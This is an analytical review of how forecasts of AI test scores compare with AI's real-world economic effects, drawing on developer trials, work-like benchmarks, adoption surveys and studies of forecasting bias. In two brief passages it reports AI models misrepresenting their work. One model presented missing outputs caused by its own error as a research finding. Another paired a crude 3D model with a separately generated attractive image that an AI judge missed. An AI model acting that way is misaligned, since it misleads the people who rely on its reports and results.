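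The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If organisations are the obstacle, practical effects will grow slowly even after models improve. If the models lack some ability that jobs require, effects could grow quickly once developers add it.

Several things have to happen before a high test score leads to a practical effect. The model has to handle tasks that are messier than the test's, often without information that everyone in the office has. Someone usually has to check its output and fit it into a larger system. The organisation then has to use the model widely, and may have to change how its staff work before it gains much.

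Suppose an agent's code passes the tests on 80% of coding tasks, but reviewers would accept only half of that code. The agent then does acceptable work on 40% of the tasks. If a team gives the agent a quarter of its tasks, the accepted work covers 10% of the team's total. The company's output may still rise by less than 10%, because something other than coding may be limiting it.

### Whether code that passes tests is good enough to use

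The figure of one half comes from an experiment by METR (2026) on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where a solution counts as correct if it passes automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also has to agree to add the solution.

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written solutions from five models released between mid-2024 and the autumn of 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had used and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%.

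Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions rather than the tests. Some rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The gap seemed to be widening by about 10 points a year, but this trend was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released. The result supports forecasting less usefulness than benchmark scores alone would suggest, but it doesn't show that this adjustment should grow over time,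 and it doesn't cover any model from 2026.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. In its review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that also works. This seems to have been rare on SWE-bench Verified. When METR's maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected acceptable code.

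### Trials with software developers

METR had already tested more directly whether AI makes programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When allowed AI, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

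The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, asked them to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. Both groups expected AI to save a lot of time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The table also includes the results of a second trial, which began in August 2025.

| Forecast or result | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
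|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | |
| Result in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later result, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later result, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The three groups clearly overestimated a practical effect, in a rare case where a randomised experiment could settle the question. But this is only one result, so their errors are not three independent pieces of evidence. The forecasts were also reasonable given two earlier experiments, which found that AI cut the time needed for artificial tasks, such as writing a very simple web server, by 56% and 21%.

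The developers predicted reasonably well how long their tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged AI's contribution, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them time.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that developers expected too much of AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. The other four were the size of the projects (more than a million lines of code on average), the developers' long experience with them, the AI's lack of access to unwritten knowledge about the code, and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. The trial was too small to show how much each cause mattered.

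These conditions were unusually hard for AI, and Becker and colleagues warn that it could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. The choice of tasks may also have hidden some of the benefit. In the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting because they might have to be done without AI.

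That problem became much worse in the second trial. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, but some people refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

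METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial found, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much. Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing people and tasks and estimates a time saving of about 20%, under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the newest tools, but it is still good evidence that the experts' 2025 forecasts were too high.

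### Working faster and producing more value

People report much larger gains than either trial found. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, which would mean spending 67% less time on a task. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

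AI can make a task much faster without adding much value, because it changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week. But the researcher would never have spent a week on it, and the display may add little to the project.

Even the figures for value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public examples of work by only two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

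A gain for one programmer can also create work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers continued to produce more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than their output. This suggests that a forecast based on one person's speed will overestimate the gain for a whole team. Growth rates alone don't show that the teams were worse off, since the benefit of the extra code may outweigh the harm from a large increase in a small number of bugs.

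### Remote Labor Index and GDPval

Two newer benchmarks use tasks that resemble paid work. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers had been paid to do, mostly on the platform Upwork. In February 2026, the best model scored 74% on GDPval, and a different model scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

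| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects | 1,320 tasks written by professionals |
| Typical output | 3D models, animation, design, audio | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 2.5% | 47% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |
| Later score, 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 83% (GPT-5.4) |

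On both benchmarks, human experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also requires that a reasonable client would accept the work. Because the two standards are similar, the difference in scores must come mostly from the tasks and the tools.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point to the longer projects and to models' weakness with images, video and sound. Later results favour the second reason. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at quick jobs such as transcribing a piece of music.

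Early scores on the Remote Labor Index were also low because the agents were badly equipped. Brand and Burnham report that the agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. In the mid-2026 tests, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. These changes probably account for some of the rise to 15.8%, scored by Claude Fable 5. The model mattered too, since GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% in the same round of tests, although with a smaller budget.

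Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that about 46% of the earlier agents' failed projects were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete, for example because a video stopped early. Some failures are hard to notice. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. An AI judge tends to miss such flaws because it would have to open and inspect the 3D file to notice them. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human judges.

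Scores on GDPval also rose quickly. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports the original score of 47% for Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in the spring of 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 points on Artificial Analysis's own version of the benchmark, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. But that version compares models only with each other, so its scores don't measure how close the models are to professionals.

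In early 2026, someone could have cited one benchmark score to claim that AI could do 74% of digital work, or another to claim 4%. This gap between two benchmarks is another example of uneven capability, not evidence that benchmark scores differ from effects on work. Neither test includes a company's wider plans or conversations with a client, and Brand and Burnham think that even if AI got perfect scores, people would delegate and check more work, but their jobs would not be fully automated.

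AI can also affect freelance work before it scores well on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that was supposed to predict such effects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, based on 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work that language models do best, and a freelancer's price became a better predictor of who got hired. AI could complete hardly any whole projects on the index during those years, but a client who can do part of a job with a chatbot may hire nobody, or hire someone cheaper for the rest.

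### Tasks that are almost good enough

Epoch AI tried to avoid the problems of artificial tests by giving models its own employees' work, such as planning research and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

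The work on every Epoch task would still have needed revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. An employee who knew the subject would have had to notice the mistake before anyone could use the results.

Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic effects lag behind its scores because a model can earn a high score on a task without being able to take it over. A model that meets 65% of the requirements may save an employee some time, but the employee still has to do the task. If the model meets all of them, Epoch can hand the task over. Fable 5.1 usually got simple charts right on the first try, for example, so Epoch had already removed them from the test and partly automated them in its daily work.

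If many tasks work like this, steadily improving scores could have little effect for years and then a large effect in a short time. Forecasters who expect effects to follow scores would be too optimistic at first, while those who later extend the slow trend in effects would be too pessimistic.

Scores have also risen fast on APEX-Agents, another test of office work. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and law, and the model must find what it needs among irrelevant files. The best score was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mercor has revised the test, so some of the increase may come from the new version.

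### Adoption, profits and reorganization

By late 2026 AI was common at work, but few people used it every day. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of US businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, used AI. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI for work at least a few times a year, and 16% daily.

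AI's effect on profits was harder to find. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 37% of the companies it surveyed saw any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before, even though models had improved greatly. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But profit is an imperfect measure of usefulness. If all firms in an industry use AI to cut costs, competition may force them to lower prices, passing the benefit to their customers. The figure also doesn't show whether the effect grew at companies that already had one.

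AI could help its users a lot and still have only a small effect on the whole economy. People used generative AI in an estimated 5.7% of US work hours around the end of 2025. If it made those hours 30% more productive, total output would rise by about 1.7%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.6% a year, which economists would struggle to separate from ordinary changes in growth. The effect would be larger if AI's users do more valuable work than average, and smaller if they spend the time saved on unimportant tasks.

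AI companies should face the fewest obstacles to adopting AI, because their staff understand the models, want to use them and can get the newest ones first. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that models are quickly getting better at AI research. Yet Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate.

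The company's account soon became less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building newer AI a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). This doesn't necessarily conflict with the October analysis. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could be helping a great deal while progress stays steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came after the analysis. But the analysis used measurements, while his statement included no figure for how much AI had helped.

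Less direct evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. The company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it. The extra code could also include many programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

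### Practical effects that came quickly

OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year between them by July 2026, months ahead of forecasts. This suggests that AI's practical effects are not always slow. Some of the money may have gone on experiments, because customers can pay for a product before they know whether it helps. That explanation becomes less convincing as customers continue to pay more.

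Some large engineering projects were also finished only a few months after they had seemed implausible. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

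These projects avoided most of the obstacles that slowed the developers in METR's 2025 trial. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so little context is missing, and engineers can compare the two automatically. A few people can decide to go ahead, and users don't have to change anything. The projects also needed much better models than those used in the trial. But rewriting a program doesn't by itself give customers anything new, so even a very fast rewrite may have a small economic effect.

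Cyberattacks are a harmful example. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, though the regulator's count doesn't show how many.

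Careful organisations adopt AI slowly, but this is not true of all practical uses. Attackers do not need a regulator's approval or colleagues' cooperation, and they lose little when an attempt fails. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useless as an employee, but a criminal can make a large profit by using it to break into companies, and the victims bear the harm from its mistakes.

Patel's explanation and Narayanan and Kapoor's each fit only part of this evidence. The rewrites and the growth in revenue suggest that people adopt AI quickly once it can do something they want, as Patel expects. But the share of companies reporting an effect on profit has not changed, which suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are right that many organisations are slow to benefit. Both can be true because the fast cases needed few people to change how they worked.

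### Spending and use compared with output and jobs

Spending on AI and its use for particular tasks grew quickly, while total economic output and employment changed little. This narrower divide fits the evidence better than one between benchmark scores and practical effects. It groups revenue with benchmark scores, although revenue and cyberattacks are both real-world outcomes.

One reason for the difference is scale. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion of revenue is less than 0.1% of it. AI companies' revenue could grow several times over and still be too small to see in national statistics.

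Another reason is that the spending is probably concentrated. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where the best models pay off most, such as software, finance and chip design. Their evidence is limited, and they use the prediction to justify a benchmark that covers only such fields. But the prediction fits the Census Bureau's finding that computing and publishing firms are more than twice as likely as the average business to use AI. National figures for output and jobs also include all the industries that have barely started using AI.

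The mix of jobs can change even if the total number doesn't. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with Upwork, finds that clients are asking for different combinations of skills and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Together with the 7% fall in demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI, this suggests that some freelancers are losing work while others gain it. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from optimism about AI and jobs, so the finding about larger budgets deserves more caution than the fall in demand.

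This divide describes where AI's effects have appeared, which doesn't quite match where forecasters went wrong. A gap between scores and effects leads to overprediction only when forecasters fail to allow for it. People underestimated revenue, but most of the forecasters Todd reviewed correctly expected little change in output and employment. Those who expected too much were mainly company heads predicting that AI would soon transform companies or professions, and the experts who predicted the result of METR's 2025 trial.

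The gap could also shrink quickly. If people used AI in 20% of US work hours instead of 5.7%, and it still made those hours 30% more productive, output would be about 6% higher than without AI. Reaching that level in three years would add more than a percentage point to annual growth, which would be easy to see. Forecasts of almost no economic effect, based on the past few years, would then be too low.

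## How the choice of forecasters and questions affects the pattern

The people who overestimated what AI would do at work were mostly company heads and other public figures, while those who underestimated its test scores were mostly participants in tournaments and surveys. Some of the pattern could therefore come from who made the forecasts, even if test scores and practical uses were equally hard to predict. The choice of questions and when forecasts are graded can also produce such a pattern.

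### Who makes the forecasts

People who publish bold short-term forecasts tend to expect impressive AI soon. Suppose 100 people predict when an event will happen, with dates spread evenly over the next 20 years, and it happens after ten. Their predictions are unbiased on average. But if only those who expect it within five years publish their dates, all 25 public forecasts will be too early.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, acknowledges this selection effect. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that it grades, nine overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was partly correct, and one was correct. Gary Marcus made the correct one, predicting that no system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

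Six of the nine overpredictions were about what models could do, rather than about jobs or harm. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, but the best score was 37.2%. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If the pattern held here, both forecasts would have been too low.

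Less than a year after the deadline, neither prediction looked far off. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, just short of the predicted 75%. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for a result of that kind. A grader who checked only whether the result came by the forecast date would count the researchers' median as a hit and McLau's forecast as a miss, although McLau's was far closer.

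The AI Forecast Ledger's record of one hit in five settled claims has the same weakness. The hit was AI's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given a 2.3% chance. The same event therefore counts as a success in the Ledger and a large underprediction in the tournament. The Ledger credits the forecast to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had bet on it against the researcher Paul Christiano. A person can take such a bet at good odds while thinking the event unlikely. The Ledger's misses also overlap with those in *2025 in AI predictions*, since both include Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human and Amodei's about 90% of code.

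Todd's comparison of different groups over the same 18 months is better evidence. Company leaders expected progress slightly too early, AI experts expected it too late, and superforecasters and the public expected it later still. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. These groups were mostly forecasting the same kind of progress, so differences between tasks can't explain why they erred in opposite directions.

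The rule is loose, because it covers everything from arriving on time to taking three times as long. It also wouldn't have worked for Musk's 2019 promise of a million robotaxis within about a year, which is still far from true seven years later. Company heads need investors and customers, so they have a reason to overpromise on any subject. But they also see models before the public does, which probably makes them more accurate about the next model than about regulators or rare situations on the road. The choice of forecaster and the kind of task may therefore both matter.

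### Which questions people ask and remember

Researchers usually build a new benchmark so that current models do badly on it, and most forecasting questions ask for the best score so far, which can't fall. As a result, even a calibrated forecaster's misses will look lopsided in percentage points. This doesn't by itself make forecasts too low, since the forecaster's median will still be too high about as often as it is too low.

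Suppose the record on a new test is 5% and three scores are equally likely a year later: 5% (no progress), 20% (a rise of 1.56 in log-odds) and 54% (a rise of 3.12). A forecaster who knew these odds perfectly would give a median of 20%, which would be 15 points too high in the first case, right in the second and 34 points too low in the third. On average, that median would still be about 6 points too low. Outcome percentiles avoid this problem because they depend on the forecaster's whole distribution, but most popular accounts of AI's surprises give the gap in points.

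People also choose which benchmarks to talk about after they know the results. The 2021 Hypermind contest covered four benchmarks, and the forecast for one of them, robust image accuracy, was too high. But MATH, where the crowd's forecast was almost 38 points too low, became the standard example of AI beating expectations. A reader who knows only that example will think the crowd was more biased than it was.

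Questions about benchmarks and forecasts about practical use also differ in form. Benchmark questions mostly ask for a number that starts low and has been growing, while many of the famous forecasts about practical use were that a large change would happen by a deadline. When the AI Digest survey and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about AI companies' revenue, which also started low and grew quickly, the forecasts were too low, as they were for many benchmarks. This suggests that some of the apparent difference between tests and practical use comes from comparing growing quantities with deadlines. It can't be the whole explanation, because forecasters gave too low a probability to the Olympiad gold medal, a yes/no event, and too high a number for public concern about technology.

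Selective memory probably adds to the effect. A failed promise about driverless cars stays interesting for years, and Brooks grades such promises every January. Few people go back to a forecast that came true, because by then the advance seems ordinary. Moravec correctly predicted small robot vacuum cleaners, but accounts of how people overestimated robots rarely mention this.

*2025 in AI predictions* includes a more recent example, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser's prediction that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was probably at least 16 hours, so the forecast came true if succeeding half the time is enough. The 80% time horizon was only about three hours, so a stricter grader could disagree.

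Twelve of the 16 predictions the collection lists for 2026 are that something will have arrived by a certain time, such as AI that does any job on a screen better than a person. These predictions can be wrong only by being too early. Only a few sceptical ones, such as Marcus's prediction that domestic robots will be "all demo and very little product", could turn out to underestimate progress.

### When the forecasts are graded

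Forecasts of when an AI advance will arrive tend to look too slow when an analyst grades them early, because an advance that beats its predicted date can be counted immediately, while a late one can't be identified until that date has passed.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster predicts dates for 100 unrelated events, each with a median of ten years and the same chance of happening every year until it does. After t years, the expected share that has happened is 1 − 2^(−t/10), which is about 19 events after three years. All 19 are early because they happened before their ten-year medians, and none of the others can be late yet. An analyst who counts only the events that have happened will conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated the pace of change.

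If the analyst counts only events that have happened, waiting longer reduces the bias slowly. After 20 years, 75 events have happened, 50 before the median date and 25 after it, so two thirds of those counted were early. The correct method at the ten-year mark is to count the 50 events that have not yet happened as late, which gives an even split.

Before that mark, an analyst can compare the number of events with the number the forecaster expected. The table shows what would happen in the first three years if the forecaster's ten-year median were right, double what it should be, or half what it should be.

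| Actual median wait | Events expected by year 3 | Events that happen by year 3 | Share of those that are early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (forecasts too slow) | 19 | 34 | 100% |
| 10 years (forecasts right) | 19 | 19 | 100% |
| 20 years (forecasts too fast) | 19 | 10 | 100% |

In all three cases, every event that has happened came earlier than forecast, so the bias shows only in the number of events that have happened. Dillon also compared counts to correct for early grading.

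Early grading has the opposite effect when many people forecast the same event. In the earlier example, 100 people gave dates spread evenly over 20 years. If the event has not happened after three years, 15 of those dates have passed, and all 15 forecasts were too early. The other 85 can't be graded yet, including the 50 or so that will prove too late.

Public claims about AI are mostly of this second type, because many people give dates for the same few events, such as AI that can do everything a person can. The most optimistic people set the shortest deadlines, so their claims are settled first. All five settled claims on the AI Forecast Ledger had deadlines in 2021 or 2025. The six open ones include the claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that general AI is five to ten years away, and Yann LeCun's claim that human-level AI is about a decade away. If such AI arrives in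 2028, both men will have predicted it too late, but the record can't show that until then.

Timing alone can therefore make survey forecasts look too slow and public figures' forecasts look too fast. It explains part of Todd's finding that the panel's forecasts for 2030 were too low. But it can't explain the misses on MATH and MMLU in 2022, because the Hypermind contest graded forecasts for every benchmark on the same fixed date.

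### AI compared with other subjects

For the study that Tabarrok described, a Tel Aviv University team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered 12 subjects over ten years, with deadlines from hours to years away. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the chance of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chance of events involving elections.

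The technology result suggests that forecasters overpredict, the opposite of what Todd found for AI. But it covers technology in general, so the bias may not apply to AI, and it doesn't separate test scores from products. The similar bias for conflict suggests a cause that isn't specific to technology. Questions about wars, treaties and new products are often about whether something will change before a deadline, and most things don't change by a given date. Dillon's short-term AI questions, where forecasters also expected too many events, fit this explanation.

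Gilead's team also found that the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. After that, accuracy improved mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen. An early version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, concludes from such results that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed."

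Decker (2026) objects in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a weak test. In a sport without draws, a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but give no information about who would win. Decker prefers the Brier score, where lower is better. It equals the calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, plus a term for how unpredictable the events are. The 50% market scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A market that gives one team a 100% chance in every match and is wrong in 1% of matches has a small calibration error, but its score is much lower, at 0.0001 − 0.2401 + 0.25 = 0.01.

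Calibration is still the part that matters for the asymmetry, because bias is a calibration error. But Decker's example shows that forecasts can match the average while missing differences between events, including any difference between benchmarks and practical uses.

Metaculus analysed its record on 152 resolved AI questions after critics called its yes/no forecasts close to chance. It reported scores for both its median forecast and a forecast that weights forecasters by their track record.

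| | 64 yes/no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score, treats a numerical forecast as a series of yes/no forecasts (will the value be below 10, below 11, and so on) and averages their Brier scores. "No knowledge" means always answering 50% on yes/no questions, or spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range on numerical ones.

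The crowd clearly knew something about AI, especially on numerical questions. When Metaculus simulated outcomes in which the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than the crowd's actual score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. With only 64 questions, the result is therefore consistent with either perfect calibration or a moderate bias.

Neither score shows whether forecasters expected progress to be faster or slower than it was. The questions ranged from model capabilities to export bans, new laws and funding for laboratories, which makes them too varied to test the asymmetry. One of Metaculus's researchers noted that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, so those misses are weak evidence of a bias in either direction.

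### What a fair test needs

The same people have to forecast both benchmarks and practical effects to separate the effect of the kind of task from that of the kind of forecaster. The 2016 survey of AI researchers partly did this for mental and physical tasks. A test for practical effects could pair each benchmark with a practical use of the same ability, such as a coding score with the share of AI-written code that maintainers accept. Forecasters should predict a number for the same date in both cases, so that the questions have the same form.

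Whoever writes the questions also has to fix the list before the results are known, preferably by a rule, such as including every benchmark that meets certain conditions in a given month. Otherwise they can choose tests that AI seems about to pass, or promises that seem unlikely to be kept. They need to set the rules for settling each question and the scoring method at the same time.

The analyst then has to account for every question, including those about events that have not happened. For date forecasts, this means comparing the number of events so far with the number the forecasters expected, as in the table above. The analyst also has to include questions cancelled because a benchmark went out of use, since developers may abandon a test either because models have mastered it or because nobody is making progress.

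The AI Digest survey came close to meeting these conditions. The same people answered all the questions before the outcomes were known, and all the questions had the same deadline, the end of 2025. But the survey had only about ten questions, a single deadline and an unusual group of respondents.

Adding deadlines would reduce the uncertainty more than adding questions. An outcome percentile is where a result falls in the forecast distribution. If these percentiles have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 across benchmarks, their average has a standard error of about 0.16 even with 1,000 questions due on the same day, because one unexpected model can shift all the results. Four rounds in separate years would halve that error, provided that one year's surprises were unrelated to the next year's.
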